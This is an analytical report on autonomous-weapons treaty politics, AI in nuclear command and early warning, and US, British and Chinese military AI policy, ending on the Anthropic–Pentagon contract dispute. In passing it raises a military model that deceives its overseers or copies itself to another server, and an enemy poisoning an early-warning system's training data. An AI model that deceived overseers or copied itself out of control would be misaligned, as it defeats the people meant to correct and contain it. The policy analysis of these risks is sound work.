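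The number of votes in favour has hardly changed, but the requests have become more demanding. In 2023 a yes vote committed a government only to reading a report. The 163 votes in October 2026 are therefore stronger evidence of support for negotiations than the 166 in December 2024. The 163 is a committee figure. According to UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*, the plenary was expected to take up another of the committee's texts in early December.

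In 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in committee, while China, Israel and six others abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia complained that the resolution would undermine the CCW's work, and has since repeated that discussing these weapons outside the CCW would be "counterproductive" (United Nations). Russia's preference for the CCW is helped by the fact that it has a veto there but not in the General Assembly.

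The United States voted for the resolution in 2023, as nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter* reported, and again in 2024, but voted against it in 2025. It already opposed a treaty before then. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) says the 2024 text did not order negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, "vigorously opposed doing so".

A change of policy under President Trump is the more likely reason for the new vote, though the 2025 text also asked for more than the earlier ones, which might explain it. On the day of the 2025 plenary vote, the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI that did little more than arrange informal exchanges of views in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Since it opposed even informal talks, the United States is probably objecting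 to the UN's role, whatever the details of the text.

Many states support a treaty in principle, but support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states that support a binding instrument in principle and about a dozen that oppose one (Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 backed binding rules within a relatively short time. Only 50 endorsed the October timetable.

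### Does existing law already cover it?

Russia and the United States argue that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons and that each state should decide how to apply it. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, an American advocacy group, is also concerned about sovereignty and says that international rules can have lasting unintended consequences (Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*).

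Nobody disputes that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but supporters of a treaty say its general rules leave too much open. Austria told the preparatory meeting in September that it wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Earlier treaties dealt with the same problem. Before 1997, using a mine that cannot distinguish a soldier from a child was arguably unlawful, but armies disagreed about when. The mine ban settled that question for the states that joined. This argument is convincing where governments interpret existing law differently, as they do on how much control a commander needs. It is weaker where a treaty would only repeat rules that everyone accepts, as most of the September text does.

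Russia also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. If that is true of some weapons, it is a reason not to ban all of them, but the two-tier approach would ban only some. A treaty could also require tests that would show whether the claim is true.

Some supporters of a treaty would object to autonomous weapons no matter how accurate they were. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told KPBS that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Egypt's delegate argued at the UN in 2023 that an algorithm might work out what is legal but never what is ethical. People who judge weapons only by how many civilians they kill will not accept this, and battlefield data cannot settle the disagreement because it is a moral one.

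### Are definitions premature?

In September 2026, Russia and the United States joined the consensus on the GGE's working definition of an autonomous weapon. For years, opponents of negotiations could argue that governments did not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, and the consensus made that argument much weaker. A cross-regional group of states had already called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*.

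Drafters can also start without a final definition. The governments that banned cluster munitions agreed on theirs near the end of the talks. They exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and will destroy or deactivate itself electronically. Some anti-tank shells qualify because their submunitions use sensors to search for a vehicle. Negotiators of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to decide whether to restrict weapons that detect and engage targets themselves, even though the cluster munitions treaty requires that ability for the exemption.

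A more serious form of the objection is that a definition agreed now might not suit the weapons of 2040. Treaties can provide for regular review conferences to update the definition, though under the CCW's rules one country could block every update.

### Could anyone verify compliance?

One obstacle to a treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors might visit a depot of a thousand drones whose software requires a pilot to approve every strike. A week later, technicians could install a version without that requirement, and the drones would look the same. The army would also have a good reason not to let inspectors read the code, because an enemy who learned how the drones recognise a tank could learn how to disguise one.

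Supporters of a treaty often point out that other weapons bans work without inspectors. The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers has no verification system. Members of the mine ban report each year on their stockpiles, and researchers working with campaign groups do much of the checking. These bans are weaker precedents than they seem, because the weapons they cover leave evidence. Mines stay in the ground and cluster munitions scatter duds, but a crater looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

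The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. An army would record the video, sensor data and operator's commands for each attack and keep the record secret. It would give an international body only a "hash", a short code calculated from the record that no longer matches if anyone alters a single frame. If another state later complained about an attack, the army would open that one record and inspectors would check it against the hash. This would stop armies from rewriting records afterwards, but not from faking a record at the time or leaving an attack out. However, a missing record for a known strike would be suspicious.

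Drafters could also choose rules whose violations leave physical evidence. If a treaty required every autonomous weapon to carry a communications link so that a person could call off the attack, wreckage with no antenna or fibre-optic cable would be evidence of a violation. Limits on the area or duration of an attack are much harder to check. A ban on targeting people is too, unless investigators recover readable code, as they reportedly did after the Zaporizhzhia attack. Armies can easily prevent this by encrypting the code.

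Inspections before a war cannot confirm that a country will comply, but this does not show that a treaty would be useless. Governments accept the duty not to attack civilians although no inspector can confirm in advance that an army will obey it. Whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would hold depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. A drone that needs no radio link cannot be jammed, and a country facing thousands of such drones might not want to keep a promise that its enemy was secretly breaking.

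### What is a treaty worth without the main military powers?

The landmine ban is the best test of whether a weapons treaty can work without the major military powers, because the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and open trade in anti-personnel mines has almost ended. The Landmine Monitor, a research project linked to the campaign for the ban, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The number was above 6,000 again in 2024, after governments outside the treaty and armed groups laid mines in new wars.

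The mine ban treaty also influenced some countries that had not joined it, but not permanently. Apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, American forces are not known to have used anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2014 President Obama largely aligned American policy with the treaty, except on the Korean peninsula. President Trump reversed that policy in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, but agreed in 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

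Members have also begun to leave the mine ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and they argued that they could not give up a weapon their likely attacker would use. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

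In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its members have destroyed nearly 180 million submunitions. But Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both fired cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.

By contrast, all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the protocol on blinding lasers, and no army is known to have used such weapons on any scale. But few armies wanted them much, and the protocol bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep their laser rangefinders and target markers.

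Autonomous drones resemble mines more than blinding lasers because they are cheap, useful, and most attractive to the weaker side in a war. Governments near Russia would probably hesitate to join a treaty that Russia had refused, or would leave it in a crisis. Public shaming would also work less well than it did against mines, because a photograph cannot show that a drone was autonomous.

A treaty without the main powers could still keep many other countries from buying these weapons and oblige members to restrict exports of weapons and parts. That would help with one of the campaigners' main fears. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that some autonomous weapons are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or build. But such a treaty would do little for Zaporizhzhia and nothing about piloted drones. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, according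 to UN figures cited by KPBS. KPBS also reports that, for now, humans remain in control of such weapons.

### Routes outside the CCW

Willing states can hold their own conference. Canada did this for landmines in October 1996, after the CCW had produced only modest limits, and 122 countries signed a ban fourteen months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions. Both conferences could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no country had a veto. When the United States asked for exceptions to the mine ban, including one for Korea, the other countries refused and it withdrew. The treaty was stronger as a result, but the country with the most powerful army did not join.

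The General Assembly can also start negotiations by majority vote. This would bring in states outside the CCW, such as Egypt, whose delegation shouted at the conference president in November over the exclusion of non-members. Human Rights Watch argued in 2024 that a General Assembly process could also address ethics, human rights law and the spread of weapons, which get less attention in Geneva. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty was negotiated this way, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

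The Arms Trade Treaty shows one way to combine the two methods. A UN conference tried to agree on it by consensus in March 2013, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. Supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Because major exporters had helped to write the text, some of them joined, including China in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia did not join.

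| Treaty | How governments adopted it | Parties | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers protocol (1995) | CCW consensus | Over 100 | None of the Security Council's permanent five |
| Mine ban (1997) | Separate conference, voting allowed | About 160 | US, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions ban (2008) | Separate conference, voting allowed | Over 110 | US, Russia, China, India |
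| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | General Assembly vote after consensus failed | Over 110 | US, Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | UN conference, by vote | Over 70 | All nuclear-armed states |

The states that want a treaty could wait for 2028 and, if Russia blocks the result, take the text to the General Assembly as the arms trade negotiators did. Waiting would keep China and the United States involved for longer, but it would also give them and Russia two more years to weaken the text. Alternatively, the 50 states behind the October proposal could use their 25 days in 2027 to write a stronger treaty on their own. They would first have to find out how many of them would sign a treaty that the United States and Russia had rejected. The conflicting reports about France and Germany suggest that not all 50 would.

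Governments might end up with both a ban and weaker rules, as they did with mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan refuse to join the mine ban, but all five have accepted the weaker CCW rules of 1996, which restrict how armies use mines and forbid types that metal detectors cannot find.

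## Must a human decide on the use of nuclear weapons?

No treaty requires a human to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control, but they could abandon these promises without breaking a treaty. A human decision is also only a partial safeguard, because AI could mislead the leader who makes it.

### The false alarm of 1983

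Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the alert highly reliable. Petrov, who had to judge the alert and report to his superiors, told them it was a false alarm.

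He later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars showed nothing. He admitted he had not been certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

Popular accounts may overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. He could not launch anything himself, and Russia said in 2006 that its leaders would have needed confirmation from other systems before responding.

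Petrov was near the start of the reporting chain to the Soviet leadership. If a program had done his job, the leaders might have received a report of five incoming missiles, with no one to tell them that the satellites were unreliable.

People can also cause false alarms. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

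### Where AI can enter nuclear command

Armed forces control nuclear weapons through connected systems that watch for threats, prepare plans, pass messages and carry out orders. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, defines AI in these systems as software that learns from large datasets instead of following rules written in advance. Such software could be used for all of these tasks.

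| Stage | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Classify signals from satellites and radars | A reflection or a test launch looks like an attack |
| Analysis | Combine reports and estimate what the enemy intends | The summary leaves out evidence that casts doubt on the attack |
| Communications | Route messages and detect intruders | A false order passes as genuine, or a real order to stop does not arrive |
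| Planning | Choose targets and draft options | The leader sees several ways to attack but no way to wait |
| Launch decision | Recommend a launch or order one | The leader follows bad advice, or nobody has a chance to refuse |

Governments publish little about how much AI they already use in decisions about nuclear weapons. One public sign is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its armed services in a single command network, where AI will organise and analyse incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the plan's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. Conclusions from AI systems built for conventional war could therefore reach the people who advise on nuclear war.

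AI could also make some of these stages safer. Software trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the reflections that caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983. A missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and an American president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If AI shortened the analysis by three minutes, the president could have three more to think. RSIS worries that faster output will leave less time for deliberation and diplomacy. Either could happen, depending on whether officials use the time saved to check the warning or to respond sooner.

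But the software would be hard to test. No country has fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers would have to rely on simulations and peacetime launches. RSIS adds that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that a system ignores certain threats, and this might go unnoticed until a crisis. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, former military officials are among those who fear that false data could lead to a hasty launch.

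### What the last human can see

Imagine that an American president has eight minutes to respond to a warning of a missile attack. She sees a map with forty missiles on it, the words "high confidence" and three options that a planning program has drafted, but not the satellite images. She can reject all three options, but she may not think of one that the program left out. She also cannot tell whether two independent sensors detected the missiles or one program misread the data from both.

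Officials often describe the safeguard as keeping a human "in the loop". In 2012 the US Defense Department used this phrase for weapons that need an operator to select the target and authorise the attack. A human "on the loop" only supervises the weapon and can stop it. Both terms describe who can authorise or stop an attack, but not where that person's information comes from.

Automation bias can also keep people from noticing a machine's mistake. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people performing a simulated flight task sometimes followed a computer's wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The soldiers operating the system had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They shot down the jet, killing both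 crew members.

Neither case involved nuclear weapons. Nuclear officers train for false alarms, and the enormous consequences should make them more sceptical. Even so, RSIS warns that under pressure they could rely too much on recommendations that seem more objective than a colleague's opinion.

### How much protection does a human add?

Suppose an early-warning system produces one false alarm per million hours, on average (an invented figure). A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 0.9% in a year and 23% in thirty years.

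If people check every alarm and wrongly accept one false alarm in a hundred, the chance that they act on a false alarm within thirty years falls to about 0.3%. This chance is 1 − e^(−*rah*), where *r* is the number of false alarms per hour, *a* is the share of them that people accept and *h* is the number of hours.

This protection shrinks quickly if people defer to the machine.

| Share of false alarms that people accept | Chance of acting on at least one in thirty years |
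|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 12% |
| All of them | 23% |

A more accurate system could increase the danger. Suppose a new AI system produces a tenth as many false alarms as the old one. If people remain as sceptical as before, the thirty-year risk falls to about 0.03%. But if they come to trust the new system because of its good record and accept half its alarms, the risk rises to 1.3%, about five times what it was with the old system.

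The example also assumes that people are equally careful at all times. An alarm is more believable during a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack. If people accepted half of the false alarms in one tense week each year and one in a hundred at other times, the thirty-year risk would nearly double, from 0.26% to 0.51%.

One false alarm per million hours is one every 114 years. That rate is optimistic, because the American and Soviet systems had at least three serious false alarms between 1979 and 1983. However, a false alarm would not necessarily lead to a missile launch, since a leader could believe it and still choose to wait.

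### Should a machine ever be able to launch?

The main argument for automating a launch is that an enemy might kill the leaders before they can give an order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", to ensure it could still retaliate. According to former Soviet officers, the system checked for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, but a small crew in a bunker still had to launch the missiles. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that the United States needed its own AI-based system because new weapons left too little time for a president to respond.

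A system like this could make leaders less hasty, since they would not have to launch on an uncertain warning to be sure of retaliating. But states with missile submarines already have another way to retaliate, because an enemy can't easily find and destroy all the submarines. Britain's prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The commanders can look for evidence that the attack happened before they open the letter.

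Orders given in advance also show how vague the term "human control" is. A leader who programs a machine to retaliate has made a decision, perhaps years before the attack. A North Korean law from September 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. The law doesn't make clear whether a machine would launch the missiles or officers would follow standing orders.

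### What governments have promised

*"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026 by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, collects statements from every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea. The states it covers do not all promise the same thing.

| Commitment | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
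| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political understanding |
| US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | "Execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in a law |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Recommendation |

The three governments made the 2022 promise in a paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It is the broadest of the national promises because the word "informing", on a natural reading, extends it to an officer like Petrov as well as the president. But the governments have not said which actions are "critical", so each can decide for itself how much of its early warning to automate.

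American officials then pressed the other two permanent members of the Security Council to do the same. Paul Dean of the State Department told reporters in 2024 that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an important step for two rivals, but it covers much less than the 2022 promise, since a president who approved a launch because of an AI system's false warning would still have made the decision.

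Section 1638 of the American defence act says that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. "Should" makes this weaker than a ban, and a later Congress could repeal the section. In its statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the American advocacy group Encode interprets the policy as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have gone further by denying federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

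The Trump administration has kept the American promise, telling the NPT review conference in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Russia reported to the same conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role", which would still allow extensive use of AI. The conference ended that month without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so the five main nuclear powers still had no common text.

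### Why nuclear states voted against human control

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly approved its first resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

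In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution proposed by Mexico, the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until governments eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

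France, the United Kingdom and the United States said in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They also repeated their 2022 promise. The resolution does mention one benefit, that AI might help to verify nuclear disarmament, but none for early warning or command.

This objection does not fully explain the three votes, because Australia also wanted the text to say more about AI's opportunities and still voted for it. RSIS thinks the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. That seems likely, because the resolution asks them to publish their policies and tell other governments how they carry them out. The resolution also covers whole command systems, whereas the three governments had promised human control only over "critical" actions.

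Russia gave different reasons, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such discussions and should consider AI together with other strategic stability issues. He called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on definitions of "artificial intelligence" or "human control".

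Russia is right that there are no definitions. The Arms Control Association agrees, and as of July 2026 it knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. But the resolution calls for governments to develop "common understandings", which is a reasonable way to address the problem. Russia's own promise about "human involvement and judgment" is no more precise.

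Pakistan, which supports human control in principle, said the resolution overlooked both other nuclear risks from AI and differences in how states manage their weapons. India also accepts the principle. Its delegate told the UN in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

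The 2025 resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. Members may therefore propose a new text but need not, and it is not clear whether they have voted on one. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned that AI could increase the danger in early-warning systems, among other areas. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

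### Making the promise mean more

Other countries would struggle to check a promise of human control. Fujimoto and Benz recount how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. But no instrument can detect whether an officer or a program wrote a president's briefing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, also expired in February 2026.

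Verifying that other countries keep humans in control may matter less for nuclear weapons than for autonomous drones. An army could win battles by secretly removing the pilot from its drones, but a government that let software launch its nuclear missiles would put its own country at risk from every false alarm. Each government therefore has a reason to keep people in control even if its rivals do not. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a surprise attack might still accept the risk of false alarms in return for a faster response.

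Governments could start by promising human control over early warning as plainly as they promise it for the launch decision. A useful rule would require two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, to detect an attack, and would forbid any single AI system from interpreting data from both. Officers should be able to see the original data and practise rejecting false alarms that the software rates as certain. The share of false alarms they accept in these exercises would be a better measure of human control than whether a person is present at the last step.

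Leaders also need time to question what they are told. Since 1998 India has sponsored a UN resolution that encourages governments to take nuclear weapons off high alert. If missiles took hours to prepare, officials would have time to discover most false alarms before anyone could act on them. But a country whose missiles are easy to destroy may fear losing them while it waits, and in a crisis each side might rush to prepare its missiles first.

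## What limits apply to armed forces that use frontier AI?

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits what armed forces may do with frontier AI, but no treaty specifically covers the technology, and the main AI laws exempt military use. Armed forces otherwise follow policies that their own governments set and can change. In 2026 the United States replaced several cautious policies with ones that favour speed. It also shut Anthropic out of Pentagon work after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models.

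### Laws that exempt the military

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024 with a similar exemption: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Governments also need not apply the treaty when they protect national security, though they must still respect international law, including human rights law.

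The word "exclusively" narrows the EU exemption. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies has to follow the Act, but one that builds a targeting program only for a defence ministry does not.

The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. That reasoning works for air strikes, since international humanitarian law has detailed rules about whom an army may attack. But it has no rule about testing whether a model deceives its overseers or can copy itself to another server. If a model from a purely military project escaped, its makers would not have to send the reports that the EU's Code of Practice expects from companies.

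Human rights treaties, constitutions and criminal law still bind soldiers and intelligence officers. These laws usually protect a country's own residents better than people in a war zone, and courts often defer to governments on national security.

### What the Pentagon checks before it fields an autonomous weapon

Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first American policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Under the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The developers of a drone that searches for tanks by itself, for example, would have to meet these requirements:

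- Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development. A similar panel must approve the drone again before the military fields it.
- Tests must show that the drone works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The drone must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions.
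- Lawyers must review whether the weapon is legal.

Some weapons don't need review by the senior panels, including human-supervised guns that defend ships and bases against missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense.

Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy in 2023, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise "appropriate" judgement hours before an attack by deciding where to send a drone and what it should look for.

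Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had needed to go through it, which Breaking Defense took to mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had granted waivers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Lawmakers will learn of waivers from these reports, but not how carefully the panels examine the weapons they approve.

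The directive also excludes cyber weapons. Horowitz said other policies governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The self-copying military program that Dubber and Lazar worry about would therefore not need the directive's review.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued the update. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how he would manage the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement (Gallego (2026)). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a modest update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means (Tan (2026)).

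Congress could make the rules harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the review into law and explain what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, which would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

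These rules would give "appropriate" a clearer meaning, though the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do much of the testing. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and it had not moved by the autumn, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Senator Jack Reed, the Democrat who introduced most of the rules' text, is in line to chair the committee in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so the rules could return if this bill fails.

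### From caution to speed

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and the White House published a framework that barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights. Agencies also could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people, and they had to keep a human involved in the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

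These prohibitions no longer apply in that form. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but does not repeat the condition on casualty estimates. New restrictions could appear in a classified annex or in a separate policy that officials had 90 days to write. The rule on nuclear decisions remains as a promise to other governments and as a statement of policy in the 2025 defence act.

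The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thinks the memorandum only pays "lip service" to constitutional rights (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption. But Trump's memorandum does require AI to be reliable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. This requirement would help guard against loss of control if the Pentagon tested for it seriously.

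In the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth had already called for an "AI-first" force and told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. He judged that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, and he wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to test how a new model behaves under pressure, which mattered a great deal in Payne's war games.

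In October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published rare evidence on how the Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines. It surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations.
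- Four said the requirements for their projects did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment.

The office that helps teams apply the principles had ten authorised posts but only three staff. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten officials cannot represent the whole department. Even so, while a developer should find risks early, not knowing who will monitor a finished system is harder to excuse.

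The Pentagon is reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth ordered officials to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, with an emphasis on rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Two months later the project's leaders set near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

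### British and Chinese policy

Britain's published policy resembles Directive 3000.09. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon or by setting its limits in advance. The ministry said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In 2024 it issued detailed instructions on applying its ethical principles to AI projects.

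China says it wants weapons to remain under human control, but the ban it has proposed is very narrow. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, so adding an off switch would exempt it from the ban. China has not published a review procedure like the American one, which makes its practice even harder to judge.

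### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy that Anthropic had written for government customers. In September, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises it. The two sides signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

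On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement refusing the demand. He wrote that officials had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. That law can compel companies to supply goods for national defence. He called the threats contradictory because they implied that Claude was both a danger and a necessity. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label.

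Formal notices followed on 4 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" able to disrupt or manipulate a system |
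| Ruling | August 2026: label unlawful | 25 September 2026: label lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Latest step | Ruling still in effect in late September | Government opposes a rehearing, 18 November |

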